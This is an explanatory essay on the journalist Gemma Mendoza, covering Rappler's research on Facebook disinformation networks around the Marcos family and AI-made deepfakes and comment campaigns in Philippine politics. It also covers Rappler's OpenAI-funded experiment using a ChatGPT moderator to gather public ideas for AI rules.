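# Gemma Mendoza on AI disinformation and Rappler's public consultation on rules for AI

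## Gemma Mendoza and Rappler's research on disinformation networks

Gemma B. Mendoza is a Filipino journalist who heads digital services at Rappler, a Philippine online news organisation, and leads its research on disinformation. Rappler began in 2011, and its best-known founder, Maria Ressa, won the Nobel Peace Prize. Since 2016, Mendoza and her colleagues have studied how political falsehoods spread on Facebook and who promotes them. Her later work also covers generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. In 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, funded a Rappler team that included Mendoza to test a way of asking the public what rules AI should follow.

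She came to journalism after five years working at the Philippine Senate, according to Rappler's *About Gemma B. Mendoza*. In January 2001 she joined the investigative magazine Newsbreak as a researcher and writer, and in 2006, as its online editor, she oversaw its move from print to the web. When the broadcaster ABS-CBN partnered with Newsbreak in 2008, she moved to the broadcaster's news site, ABS-CBNNews.com, and later became its editor-in-chief. Newsbreak became part of Rappler in 2011, according to POINT Talks' *Gemma B. Mendoza*. That year she helped launch Rappler's Facebook page, Move.PH, five years before she began investigating Facebook. Some of her work appears under the name Gemma Bagayaua-Mendoza.

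Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread on purpose rather than by honest mistake. Networked propaganda is Rappler's name for messages that someone pushes through many linked pages, groups, channels and accounts to make them look like independent opinion. A fact-check can establish whether a claim is true, but researchers have to examine the accounts posting it to find out whether the posters knew it was false and whether fifty apparent posters are really fifty people.

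### The 26 accounts

In the autumn of 2016, an investment analyst, John Victorino, sent Rappler a list of 26 Facebook accounts that he found suspicious. In *How investigating a set of Facebook accounts revealed a coordinated effort*, Vernise Tantuco and Bagayaua-Mendoza describe the investigation that followed. Tantuco was a member of Mendoza's research team. Facebook mattered because nearly 97 per cent of Filipinos online were on it, according to the Government of Canada's *From 'likes' to leaders*.

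The team began by entering the profile details in spreadsheets and checking them. One user, "Mutya Bautista", claimed to be a software analyst at ABS-CBN, but the company told Rappler that she did not work there, and her photograph showed a Korean pop singer. Reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture online, traced many of the remaining portraits to celebrities and one to a porn site. These are the strongest checks in the case because they establish that a profile does not belong to the person it describes. They don't identify who runs the profile, and a sincere supporter using a false name would also fail them.

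All 26 accounts also had fewer than 50 friends each. Bautista had 17, yet she belonged to more than a hundred groups, including campaign groups, communities of Filipinos overseas, and buy-and-sell groups. Most Filipinos use Facebook to keep up with friends and family abroad, so an ordinary user tends to have many friends and comparatively few groups. This mismatch would be weak evidence on its own, but together with the false identities it persuaded Tantuco and Bagayaua-Mendoza that the accounts were sockpuppets, fictional people used to bolster a point of view.

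The groups Bautista had joined had over 2.3 million members in total. This is only a potential audience, and people in several of the groups are counted more than once. Nobody outside Facebook knows how many members saw a given post.

The accounts also seemed to have a common purpose. Their earliest posts and photographs dated from the last quarter of 2015, before the May 2016 election, in which Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos Jr. was running for vice president. His father had ruled the country from 1965 to 1986, much of that time under martial law. The accounts consistently denied the abuses of those years and attacked the son's rivals. Two of them shared the same debunked story about Leni Robredo, who had just won the vice presidency, on the same day and with the same caption, including the punctuation. Identical wording points to a common source for the text, though real enthusiasts also paste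 captions. Another newsroom's guidelines, in Philstar's *Information Disorder*, treat similar wording and suspicious timing only as leads to test against other signals.

The best lead came from the websites that the accounts promoted. Google gives each customer of AdSense, its advertising service for site owners, a unique number, which appears in the source code of every page that carries the customer's ads. Three of the sites had the same number, so whoever held that AdSense account was earning from all three, which is strong evidence of common control. An old registration record for one site, OKD2.com, named a man in the province of Batangas. One of the 26 accounts used his name, and another account in his name chatted with some of the sockpuppets.

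Tantuco and Bagayaua-Mendoza call him the "potential" puppet master, and their caution is justified. The advertising number links the sites to one another, but the evidence linking the sites to the accounts is circumstantial. The money trail runs from advertisers to a site owner and shows no payments from politicians to anyone. A person could run such a network for a client, out of conviction, or for clicks.

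Facebook eventually removed the accounts and the pages and groups connected to them. The company can see login and payment records that reporters can't, so a removal helps corroborate that something was wrong with an account, though the company rarely says who was paying.

The nearest thing to an exception came in March 2019, when Facebook announced in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From the Philippines* (2019) that it had removed 200 pages, groups and accounts, which it linked to a network organised by Nic Gabunada. About 3.6 million accounts followed at least one of the pages, and the network had spent around $59,000 on Facebook ads since 2014. According to The Star's *Facebook removes online network in Philippines over ‘inauthentic behaviour’* (2019), Gabunada was a former chief executive of the advertising firm Omnicom Media Group Philippines and had said that he managed Rodrigo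 Duterte's online campaign for president in 2016. Facebook did not name a client, however, and the $59,000 covers only Facebook ads, not wages.

Some of Rappler's exposés were the work of Mendoza's colleagues. Rappler's *About Don Kevin Hapal* credits Hapal, now its head of data, with the investigation behind one of Facebook's biggest takedowns, which removed 220 pages, 73 accounts and other assets with a combined following of 43 million.

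### Sharktank and the Marcos series

Rappler had spent weeks working manually on 26 accounts. To cover more, it built Sharktank, a database that automatically collects posts from public Facebook pages and groups. Sharktank covered roughly 40,000 pages by August 2019. By July 2021, it held more than 382 million posts from 68,097 pages and 23,736 groups, according to Rappler's later study *Patient Zero*. The database shows who posted what, when, and how many people reacted. It cannot access private groups or messages, or measure how often Facebook showed people a post. Because it covers only the public pages and groups Rappler already knows about, it is a poor basis for estimating what fraction of Philippine Facebook is propaganda.

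The database supplied the evidence for a three-part series in November 2019 on the Marcos family. Mendoza wrote the second part, as a footnote in *Patient Zero* confirms. The closing credits list Tantuco as a contributor to all three parts and Akira Medina as a contributor to the first. In February 2020 Mendoza, then Rappler's head of research, presented the findings of the whole series at a briefing for Rappler members.

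Rappler reported in the first part that, as of 5 September 2019, Sharktank had tracked over 360 pages and over 280 groups supporting the family. Page creation picked up in 2014, around the time the dictator's widow, Imelda Marcos, called her son "qualified" to run for president, with another burst before their daughter Imee's successful Senate run in 2019. These dates are approximate because they are based on the first post Sharktank spotted from each page.

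The evidence that the 640 pages and groups formed a network is that they systematically shared and amplified one another's content, and that Facebook had already removed some of them for spam or for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, its term for accounts that work together while hiding who is behind them. Their number alone does not prove coordination, and a fan page is not necessarily fake. The Inquirer's *Troll armies wage ‘history war’ to push Marcos comeback* separately reported some 100 active pro-Marcos pages and groups with more than 6 million followers in total. The two newsrooms evidently counted differently, but both found a large operation.

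Mendoza wrote the second part, which covers the claims about money. In 2003 the Philippine Supreme Court ordered $658 million from Marcos deposits in Swiss banks forfeited to the state, after finding that the sum was far out of proportion to the family's lawful income. A May 2014 post by a page called Pinoy Rap Radio claimed that no later government could show any proof of theft. Rappler fact-checked the post in November 2018 and found that it had more than 331,000 shares and 369,000 reactions. The page then deleted the post without a correction. Another page said the family fortune was gold from the Tallanos, supposedly a royal family of a precolonial kingdom called Maharlika, but historians know of no such kingdom. One version of that story got 80,000 shares.

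Together, the fact-checked content that Mendoza listed drew over a million shares, reactions and comments. Pinoy Rap Radio's post alone drew about 738,000. If the total includes that post, as it seems to, engagement was heavily concentrated in a few items.

Other falsehoods concerned the regime's record. Posts claimed that the Philippines had been the richest country in Asia and that a dollar had cost two pesos or less. It cost 3.91 pesos when Marcos took office and 20.46 when he fell. Others smeared the family of Benigno Aquino Jr., the opposition senator whose assassination led to Marcos's downfall, or claimed that a "biased" press had hidden all this from the public. The claim about the press gave readers a reason to dismiss fact-checks in advance. In the third part, Rappler acknowledged that not all the false stories came from the Marcoses themselves, though some historians said the stories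 persisted because the family never publicly denied them.

Marcos propaganda is much older than Facebook. *The “Marcos Truths”*, a University of the Philippines study, found that the family and its allies had been producing it all along, in books made to look scholarly. But of 119 false claims that fact-checkers had debunked online, the researchers traced only around 15 per cent to the printed material, fewer than they had expected, according to VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking organisation. This is decent evidence for Rappler's view that the online campaign created new propaganda rather than reusing old pamphlets.

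This research doesn't show whether disinformation changed votes. The series pointed to Marcos Jr.'s narrow defeat in 2016 as a sign that the strategy was working. Mendoza went further after he won the presidency in May 2022 with 31.6 million votes. At a briefing that July, she called the outcome "in a way, the fruit of years of seeding narratives" and concluded that disinformation on social media had been a key factor in it, Rappler reported. *The election of Marcos Jr. in the Philippines is a big win*, from MDIF, a fund that finances independent media, makes the stronger claim that falsehoods decisively affected the result. Both claims may be right, but shares and follower counts measure activity, and people share what they already believe. To show that the campaign changed votes, researchers would have had to follow the same voters over time and record both what they saw and how their preferences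 changed, and none of this research did.

### What the audience made of it

*Patient Zero* partly filled this gap by asking people what they had seen and believed. It was written before the 2022 election and builds on a method from Internews, a media-development organisation. Mendoza led Rappler's disinformation research in 2021, but the title page credits the study to the Rappler Research Team as a whole, not to any individual.

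The team used Sharktank and CrowdTangle, a monitoring tool that Facebook owned, to trace three streams of messages about Duterte's war on drugs, the press, and martial law. It also ran two online surveys. One, on Rappler's site, drew 33,820 responses, of which 2,324 were complete and free of signs of fraud. The other reached 461 people through academic partners in six areas. The team then held focus group discussions with ten people in each area and interviewed five people per area. Most of the interviewees said they had no Facebook account.

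In the survey, 78 per cent of respondents said they could tell real news from fake. In the discussions, most participants recognised the debunked claims as dubious, but some believed them. Many had seen a claim so often that they found it hard to say where they first saw it. Some judged whether a post was true by reading the comments underneath. Astroturfing, the use of many fake accounts to simulate popular support, exploits this habit. Some said they followed pro-government influencers because news organisations don't cover everything, a complaint the propaganda pages had been repeating for years.

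Rappler takes that echo as a sign that the messages work. But people who already distrusted the press may have sought out influencers who agreed with them. The samples can't show which explanation is right. Both overrepresent college-educated people, and the smaller one also overrepresents young people. Nearly nine in ten respondents follow news organisations on social media, and the team warns that the surveys are suited to comparing subgroups, not identifying general trends. Most participants also saw through the claims, which is evidence against the strongest statements about their power, although a less educated sample might have done worse.

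The study's harshest finding is that the platforms limited the reach of reporting on the government's failures during the pandemic. They promoted official government channels and made it harder to share any story that mentioned COVID-19, including stories from established newsrooms. Meanwhile, state actors were spreading falsehoods. In September 2020, after a Rappler investigation, Facebook took down dubious pages and identified Philippine military officials as their administrators.

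### Platforms or political money

Mendoza argues for platform accountability, the demand that technology companies answer for harms that their products' design and their own neglect make possible. She starts from the limits of fact-checking, her own trade. Fact-checkers took four and a half years to reach the Pinoy Rap Radio post. In her July 2022 briefing, she said debunking helps against accidental sharing because it lets platforms label false posts, but she compared removing posts one at a time to whack-a-mole. Rappler reported her saying that platforms have to act against repeat offenders. At an earlier webinar of PIDS, a state think tank, she had urged the public to "call out platforms for inaction and abuse."

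*Patient Zero* makes the point more strongly, calling "algorithmic amplification of lies" the central problem. Platforms earn more the longer people stay, so they favour posts that provoke a response, and lies that make people angry do well. The study cites Washington Post reporting on a Facebook formula that gave five points to an angry reaction and one to a like. Its proposed remedies include laws to compel more disclosure. It would also treat public pages and influencers with a large reach as broadcasters, subject to the same disclosure rules as mainstream media.

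This argument has a gap, because Sharktank records what people posted and shared, not what Facebook's ranking promoted. Rappler therefore can't separate amplification by the algorithm from amplification by people paid to share. Only Facebook could do that, which is itself a reason to demand disclosure. Outsiders' access has been shrinking. In 2019, Facebook closed off the search function used in the 26-account case. CrowdTangle has since closed too, and a reporter at a small newsroom told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that she now compiles posts by hand. Rappler also has a stake in the issue. It competes with these pages for readers and is a frequent target of theirs, and Ressa told Tech Policy Press that it is one of Facebook's fact-checking partners.

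The media scholars Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Cabañes instead studied the people who run disinformation campaigns, and found an ordinary, if shameful, labour market. Strategists at the top, who have day jobs in advertising and public relations, plan a campaign from a politician's brief. They hire anonymous influencers with large followings. Operators of fake accounts, often office workers or recent graduates doing piecework, rank below the influencers. On this account, fact-checks and blacklists do not address the cause, because the clients, fees and career incentives remain. Even the insiders in the study kept quiet about how the campaigns were financed.

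*'Thank you for sharing'*, by Curato, Ong and Tapsell, describes a forum in April 2021 where ordinary citizens reached a similar view. The organisers recruited 26 Filipinos by stratified random selection, had them watch short talks by experts, and brought them together online for six hours over two days. The participants saw disinformation as another form of money politics. "Fake news is just like vote buying," said Criz, a 28-year-old housewife. Nano, an employee from Marawi City, described watching a politician bribe a radio journalist to clear his name. The group wanted a law against fake news, more public education and stronger action against political dynasties. Asked who bore most responsibility for protecting social media, they put ordinary citizens first, with politicians and the media tied for second.

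The forum is better evidence of what people conclude after a briefing than of what causes disinformation. Ong was available to answer questions throughout the first day and gave a talk on the role of public relations firms. Facebook's head of public policy also gave a talk. None of the five talks, as Curato and colleagues summarise them, made the case against the platforms' design. Two participants also doubted Rappler, and one of them named it as a source of fake news. This suggests that a newsroom under this kind of attack will have trouble leading the public response to it.

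Mendoza could best reply that the platforms make political money worth spending on disinformation. A bribed announcer reaches only one station's listeners, while an invented woman with 17 friends could post to groups with 2.3 million members at almost no cost. Even if the people paying are the real problem, someone has to find them, and in the Gabunada case it took Facebook's internal investigation to publicly link an advertising executive to the network. Fatima Gaw, a communication researcher at the University of the Philippines, connects the two explanations. At a webinar covered by The Varsitarian, she said that the platforms could also try to "investigate the insidious campaign industry" behind the propaganda. *Patient Zero* also says that candidates and parties are ultimately responsible, and it recommends that the election commission publish lists of their official pages.

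I'd be wrong to treat this as a complete answer, since takedowns have not put the industry out of business.

The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ, 2026) reported that 107 accounts with a combined reach of nearly 3 million shared a Chinese embassy attack on the organization within two hours, while most of the country slept. Much of the engagement came from accounts that were probably fake. This happened seven years after Facebook acted against Gabunada's network.

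The political scientist Cleve Arguelles wants the state to regulate social media companies, arguing in VERA Files' *Time to regulate big tech firms behind soc med platforms* that "there is no such thing as unregulated business". Philippine lawmakers have mostly targeted false content instead. Bills before Congress would let authorities order its removal and fine or jail those who fail to comply, and several would impose maximum penalties on journalists, according to Chua (2026), in *More moves to regulate online disinformation*. By September the House of Representatives had approved a bill that would make it a crime to deliberately create and spread harmful falsehoods, as CIVICUS's *Responding to disinformation can’t mean giving the government a mandate* (2026) reported. *Patient Zero* had recommended laws that force platforms to open their data. Letting officials decide what is false is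 a riskier approach in a country where the military has run its own disinformation pages.

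## Generative AI in Philippine political disinformation

Mendoza has said much less in public about generative AI than about Facebook networks, and she has said most of it at forums and on panels. In November 2024, six months before the midterm elections, she told a student forum in Iloilo City that deepfake audio could sway public opinion during a campaign (Bautista, *Rappler Prepares Iloilo Youth Leaders for 2025 Polls*). A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. On the podcast AI-FLUENT, she also discussed patterns in how people use deepfakes.

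She spoke at more length on 24 November 2025, on a panel after a lecture at the Ateneo Professional Schools. Rappler's *24th Jaime V. Ongpin lecture focuses on fighting disinformation* (2025), which the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted, reports that Mendoza wanted technology companies to be held accountable for labelling fake content. She said that "AI slop", the low-quality synthetic material filling social media feeds, had drowned out real content, and that platforms profit from deepfakes. As an example, she cited a Reuters report, based on internal documents, that Meta, Facebook's owner, charged suspected fraudsters more for ads instead of investigating them.

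This applies her platform accountability argument to new material. But the Reuters example concerns scams, not politics, and the only remark that Rappler quoted in full is about copyright. She said platforms "should not be allowed to profit from content theft" because it would kill the information and art that AI currently benefits from. Neither point is about how much political disinformation now uses AI, and the evidence on that comes from other people. One of them, the political scientist Maria Elize Mendoza, is easy to confuse with her. Maria Elize Mendoza wrote *GenAI and Electoral Disinformation* with Aries Arugay, according to the UP Diliman Department of Political Science.

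### Cheap to make, still hard to spread

A disinformation campaign has to produce messages and get people to see them. Generative AI has made production much cheaper, because it can write comments in bulk and copy a known person's face or voice. Distribution still depends on accounts, pages and followers. Two operations from 2025 had very different success in reaching people.

OpenAI described one of them in *Operation “High Five”* (2025) and linked it to Comm&Sense Inc, a Philippine marketing company. The operators had ChatGPT analyse posts about political events and suggest themes for replies. They then asked for large batches of comments on each theme, usually ten words or fewer, in English and in Taglish, a mix of Tagalog and English. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos on five channels that the operation ran. On Facebook, the comments appeared under news stories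 from mainstream outlets. Most praised Marcos, by then president, or attacked his vice president, Sara Duterte, the daughter of his predecessor. The operators also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for their service.

They posted thousands of comments. None that OpenAI found got more than single-digit likes, replies or shares, and most got none. Comm&Sense had not responded to a request for comment when the Inquirer published *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov’t drive*.

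Likes may be the wrong measure of this kind of work, though, because a reader can take in twenty friendly comments without reacting to any of them. The operators wrote in their prompts that they aimed to flood the comment sections on Facebook, and some participants in Rappler's *Patient Zero* study said they judged a post by its comments. OpenAI judged that the flooding had worked partially at best.

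The other operation spread AI-made images of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president arrested in March 2025 to face the International Criminal Court over his war on drugs. *Soft imagery, alternate realities* (Allauigan, 2026), written for the fact-checking site PressOne.PH, counted 77 posts of this "Duterte art" from a network of Facebook pages, with a peak in May 2025. The captions presented the images as real tributes made by ordinary Filipinos from coconut shells and recycled items, or sent by admirers from the Netherlands and Japan. One "shell art" picture drew 290,000 likes and 8,400 shares. A "coconut art" image drew 201,000 likes on one page, and a similar image drew 239,000 on another three days later.

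The lie was mostly in the captions of these pictures, which imitated nobody's voice. Unlike the TikTok commenters, the network had pages that people already followed, the largest with 1.1 million followers. At least two of the pages were earning money from Facebook's scheme for paying creators, and a third sold pillows showing politicians as babies and made advertisements for a nappy brand. Michel Andre del Rosario, of the Center for Information Resilience and Integrity Studies, told PressOne.PH that AI lets small operations do work that "previously required a team of 50 people". That is an expert's impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the Comm&Sense case, where software took over piecework that Ong and Cabañes had found office workers doing by hand.

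The likes should also be treated with caution, because some may have come from fake accounts, and many people who liked a coconut portrait of Duterte presumably already supported him. PressOne.PH did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

Foreign operators have the same tools. In a later case study, OpenAI (2025) reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to write English-language posts criticising Marcos and were potentially part of a covert operation from China.

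### The false order to retaliate against China

The most serious Philippine example of the audio fakes that Mendoza warned about appeared in April 2024. The original YouTube upload is gone, so *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat* (Zagrusvon, 2025), an Auckland University of Technology dissertation, reconstructed events from news reports, official statements and third-party records of the channel's activity.

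The channel, Dapat Balita, posted a slideshow of Chinese ships and Philippine coast guard vessels in the South China Sea. In the audio, a synthetic copy of Marcos's voice said he had told soldiers to "retaliate against China if necessary". It also promised an investigation of the "gentleman's agreement" that Rodrigo Duterte had supposedly made with China, and called the matter treason. Voice-cloning software needs recordings of its target, and hours of recordings are available for any president. Using still pictures made the forgery easier because the forger didn't have to match lip movements to the words.

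The timing also gave listeners reason to think Marcos might say such a thing. Philippine and American forces were about to begin Balikatan, their joint military exercise, and confrontations with Chinese vessels were already in the news.

At 8:31 p.m. on 23 April, the Presidential Communications Office denied on Facebook that the recording was genuine. Zagrusvon estimates that the video had been public for three to four days by then. Major news organisations reported the denial within hours, and platforms later removed copies and deactivated accounts. Jeffrey Dy, the official who described the government's response, gave an interview for the podcast episode *When the deepfake of the president tried to start a war*. The episode's notes describe a quicker response, with YouTube taking the video down "after a few hours". Both accounts could be right if those hours were counted from the government's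 complaint rather than from the upload.

Zagrusvon found no sign that viewers had seen an AI label or warning on the video, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because a label would have disappeared with the page. Still, a statement from the president's office publicly settled the question, not detection software. Fact-checkers could establish that no official channel had carried such a speech, but only the president's office could flatly deny the order. Such a denial works when people believe the office, but a politician caught on a genuine recording could issue the same one.

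### How common are the fakes?

The best count for an election comes from Tsek.ph, a coalition of Philippine fact-checkers. In *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race*, two of its organisers, Gonzales and Chua (2025), reviewed the altered photographs, recordings and videos that its members had debunked between 11 February and 10 May 2025, just before the midterms. Of the 35 distinct claims they found, 11 probably involved deepfakes and 24 were cheapfakes, which are misleading media made without AI by cutting, mislabelling or simple editing.

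One deepfake turned a picture that the first lady, Liza Araneta-Marcos, had posted from Rome into a video of her dancing for the Duterte camp's Senate candidates. To make cheapfakes, editors reworked a clip of the television host Vice Ganda endorsing one Senate candidate, Benhur Abalos, into endorsements of 12 others. Ten of the 11 deepfakes contained manipulated audio, which somewhat supports Mendoza's emphasis on sound.

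Thirty-five is a small number, and it covers only what fact-checkers noticed and chose to check. The most convincing deepfakes are the most likely to escape them, so the count may understate AI's share. But several of the 11 promoted financial scams or dubious products, so even fewer were meant to win votes. A clip seen by a hundred people also counts the same as one seen by a million.

Rappler's fact-check unit reported 545 fact-checks for the whole year in *Engineered lies* (2025). Of these, 155 (28.44 per cent) concerned the Duterte family and 11.93 per cent concerned Marcos. Deepfakes made up 6.61 per cent, or about 36 items, and typically advertised miracle cures. This is consistent with Tsek.ph's figure of nearly a third, because Tsek.ph counted only altered media, while Rappler counted false claims of every kind.

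The Duterte figure measures whom the false claims were about, not who made them or whether they used AI. It also reflects what fact-checkers were covering, since Duterte's arrest dominated the year's news. Rappler went further and described a "vast, organic network of real people" spreading lies they believe, but it gave no count. In the same article, it cited research by The Nerve, a data firm, that found paid advertisements and coordinated behaviour in Duterte's supporter networks. The advertisements cost from less than ₱100 to ₱8,999. Both descriptions are probably true, with paid material reaching sincere supporters who then share it without being paid.

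Other countries had a similar experience. In *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, written for the civil society alliance CIVICUS, Van Damme (2025) reviewed the 2024 and 2025 elections and concluded that the feared "deepfake election" had not happened. Cheapfakes still dominated in parts of the Global South. Van Damme also warned that video from Sora 2, which OpenAI released in autumn 2025, lacks many of the flaws that gave earlier fakes away. The Tsek.ph count ended more than four months before that release, so its two-to-one ratio is a poor guide to the next national election, in 2028. In January 2026, one page in the PressOne.PH investigation got more than a million views for a single AI reel, and the network has turned to promoting Sara Duterte for president.

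Falsehoods that don't require AI also still circulate. In October 2026, Facebook posts gave 14 December as the date of the village and youth council elections. The election commission denied this, according to VERA Files' *NO barangay, SK polls on Dec. 14* (2026).

### Labels, bans and prosecutions

The election commission responded to deepfakes with Resolution 11064, which, according to Gonzales and Chua, regulates online campaign material and requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI. A companion, Resolution 11116, prohibits discriminatory campaign practices such as red-tagging, the labelling of opponents as communist rebels. The disclosure rule lets honest campaigns keep benefiting from AI, but a person who forges a president's voice will not label the recording as AI, and the rule does not address the 24 cheapfakes.

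Labels also depend on people caring whether a video is real. In June 2025, allies of Vice President Sara Duterte shared a video in which two AI-generated schoolboys criticised her impeachment. Hult (2025) reported in *Filipino politicians share deepfake videos in a battle over impeachment* that Senator Ronald dela Rosa defended sharing it: "Even if it's AI…I agree with the point." Duterte saw no problem as long as nobody profited. The video's creator said that the boys' views came from real students. A label would have corrected the impression that the boys existed but would not have addressed their argument.

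In May 2024, George Garcia, who chairs the commission, had proposed a tougher rule that would ban AI and deepfakes from campaign material altogether, according to Caling (2024), in *Deepfakes, AI-generated disinfo threaten 2025 polls, veteran journos warn*. A ban would be simpler to apply because officials would not have to prove intent to deceive. Danilo Arao, a journalism professor and convenor of the election watchdog Kontra Daya, objected that it would also outlaw useful work. "Disinformation is not perpetrated by technology," he said, and he wanted action against the perpetrators and their networks.

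Others agree with Arao about what to target. On the panel with Mendoza, Dominic Ligot, who works on AI ethics for an industry association, proposed detecting coordinated posting and limiting its reach without policing what individuals say, Rappler reported. *NBI seeks law vs troll farms, AI deepfakes* (Escosio, 2026) reports that the National Bureau of Investigation has asked Congress for a law against troll farms, fake accounts and deceptive AI content.

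It is hard to find the people behind AI disinformation without giving the state a power it could use against innocent people. OpenAI could connect the comment campaign to a company because it could see the prompts, and the operators still tried several times to regain access after the ban. Police can't see the prompts, but they can make arrests, and the government has begun using that power. Chua reports the arrest of a former broadcaster in a cyberlibel case over allegedly fabricated medical records of Marcos.

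The House bill against deliberate falsehoods, which was awaiting Senate approval in September 2026, would also cover people who finance or direct their spread. Civil society critics warn that the bill's vague definitions could be used to silence dissent, CIVICUS reported. *Fake news bill in Philippines* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that journalists and researchers strongly oppose the bill. Some media advocates want Congress to write a broader framework for responsible AI use first, according to Eco-Business' *Philippine anti-online disinformation bill feared to threaten freedom of speech*.

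Mendoza herself favors duties on platforms to label fake content and not to profit from it. She did not discuss Resolution 11064 or Garcia's ban at the lecture. She has separately called for fact-checking, media literacy and cooperation among newsrooms, according to the Philippine News Agency's *State media lead way in combating fake news*.

Imposing duties on platforms has unusually wide support. The House bill also contains rules on political advertising, recommender systems and the business of amplifying content. Josalee Deinla, a human rights lawyer who criticises the bill's penalties, told CIVICUS that regulating these areas makes sense. The president's communications secretary, Jay Ruiz, told a House hearing that platforms must be accountable for what they spread, according to the Presidential Communications Office's *PCO pushes for social media regulation, updated standards, media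 literacy campaign*. His support calls for caution, because a government that can penalise platforms for content can also pressure them to remove its critics.

Labelling is the weaker half of Mendoza's proposal. The publication Indicator audited how platforms label AI content and found them far behind on their promises. Gemini can now check images for SynthID, Google's own invisible watermark, but a forger can use another company's software. House Bill 2312 would require a label on every deepfake, which an Inquirer opinion piece argued could also burden legitimate creative work.

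Mendoza's demand about profit is more promising. Facebook was paying some of the pages that passed off AI pictures as coconut-shell portraits, and it could stop paying them without removing posts or judging anyone's politics. This would not have affected Comm&Sense, which was paid by a client, if OpenAI interpreted the sales pitches correctly.

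## The public consultation on rules for AI

Legislators or platforms would have to introduce labels for deepfakes and limits on profiting from them. In 2023, Mendoza helped test a way for ordinary people to propose rules too. Small groups would discuss AI, and a large language model, a type of AI that generates text, would draft policy ideas from what they said.

OpenAI paid for the experiment through a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. It chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants in 113 countries and gave each $100,000, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). In the original call, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI expected each team to build a prototype, engage at least 500 participants and publish a report by 20 October, only about fourteen weeks after the planned date for choosing the winners.

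OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and then transparently decides on an outcome. It said the answers mattered less than better ways of reaching them. The experiments would not bind OpenAI's decisions, "at least for now", so a team could do everything it asked without changing any of ChatGPT's rules.

OpenAI (2023) lists five members of the Rappler team for the project *Making AI Transparent and Accountable*: Mendoza, Gilian Uy, Don Kevin Hapal, Ogoy San Juan and Maria Ressa. In September, the grantees showed their prototypes to OpenAI staff and outside researchers at a Demo Day. The event's page, OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), names Mendoza as one of four Rappler speakers. Neither list gives individual roles, so the design is best credited to the whole team.

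Rappler applied because of its experience with social media. It argued that platforms had been secretive and had spent too little on staff who understood local conditions, and that disinformation networks like those Mendoza tracks had taken advantage. The damage was worst in vulnerable democracies in the Global South, broadly the world's poorer countries. Rappler wanted people there, including those who aren't comfortable online, to have a say in global AI policy.

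### From a conversation to a rule

Ressa announced aiDialogue, a prototype chat room, at a summit in Metro Manila on 16 September, less than five weeks before the report was due. Rappler (2023) reported that anyone could register on the chat room's website and chat with its AI moderator. The consultation also included in-person and online focus group discussions and a survey, according to an attendee's notes, *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* (2023). A survey can show how many people hold an opinion, but only on questions the organisers thought to ask. In a focus group, a guided conversation among a few people, participants can bring up things the organisers missed, and the moderator can ask why they matter. Rappler hypothesised that no single format would be enough for a technology with such wide effects.

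Rappler recruited at least some participants by open invitation. It asked readers to sign up for online sessions at 5 p.m. and 9 p.m. on 17 October, each lasting about 90 minutes (Rappler, 2023). The team had already tried the process on a roadshow in Iloilo.

Rappler chose small private groups whose members had similar backgrounds. It reasoned that small sessions make it easier to check a policy idea against what somebody actually said, which should give outsiders more confidence in the result. But participants may never hear from people who would object. OpenAI's call described deliberation as understanding other people's views and reconsidering one's own, which is harder when everyone in the group has a similar background.

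Rappler prompted ChatGPT to act as a moderator called "Rai". (Rappler says its later chatbot of the same name is "vastly different".) Rai gathered typed answers, summarised them, asked follow-up questions and suggested policy ideas. In some sessions people also spoke with a human moderator, and Whisper, OpenAI's transcription software, turned their speech into text. Rappler offered both formats so that people could use the one they found more comfortable and those left behind by technology could still take part. It also wanted to see whether people express their views differently in writing and in speech.

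A policy idea was only a first draft, which human experts would have to make enforceable. For example, a nurse might say she doesn't want a computer deciding alone which patients to send home. The model might summarise this as support for human oversight and propose that people must review important AI decisions. A regulator couldn't enforce that proposal, because it doesn't specify which decisions are important or who is liable when the reviewer gets one wrong.

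The Demo Day notes give the subject of one real example, which was also about human oversight and liability. They don't include the participants' words or the text of the rule, so readers can't trace the idea back to the people who suggested it. The groups were kept small to make that possible.

In its October invitation, Rappler asked how AI should be governed, but in its article on the results, it gave the central question as how AI systems should behave. Behaviour covers what a chatbot does, such as whether it gives medical advice, which a company can change through training. Governance also covers who makes the rules and who pays for mistakes, which usually takes a law to settle. OpenAI had limited the grants to model behaviour so that it could compare versions of a model with and without a proposed policy. A rule on liability mostly falls outside that limit, but it suits the aim Rappler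 announced at the launch, to help policymakers write legislation.

### Fifteen sessions and 95 ideas

By 19 October, the day before the deadline, Rappler had held 15 consultations on aiDialogue. Four of them combined human and AI moderation. The 15 sessions produced 95 initial policy ideas. Rappler planned more in-person sessions, but in January 2024 it still put the totals at "over a dozen" consultations and at least 95 ideas.

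The count supports Rappler's modest conclusion that a language model can turn conversations into policy ideas. It doesn't show how many of the 95 ideas were distinct, or how many people would have supported any of them. Rappler reported that transparency was one of the participants' main concerns, and cited a Stanford study in which most generative AI systems did badly on transparency.

Neither of Rappler's two articles on the findings gives the number of participants, though the second says they came from all over the Philippines and from various sectors. To reach its target of 500 people in 15 sessions, Rappler would have needed about 33 in each, which is a lot for a small group. If the sessions had ten people each, like the focus groups in *Patient Zero*, they would have involved about 150, though the survey may have made up the difference. The target was achievable for at least one other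 grantee, since the pilot by Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute involved around a thousand people.

Participants recognised that AI moderation could reach more people, but more of them found the human-moderated discussions engaging, meaningful and trustworthy. They also felt heard in the human-moderated discussions. Rappler calls this initial feedback and gives no percentages. The open invitation probably made this result less likely, because people who agree to chat with an AI for ninety minutes are likely to think better of AI than people who ignore the offer. According to OpenAI's summary, some other teams found that participants they recruited online were more optimistic about AI. If a group fairly sympathetic to AI still preferred human moderators, the general public might prefer them by a wider margin, unless the combined sessions drew a different crowd.

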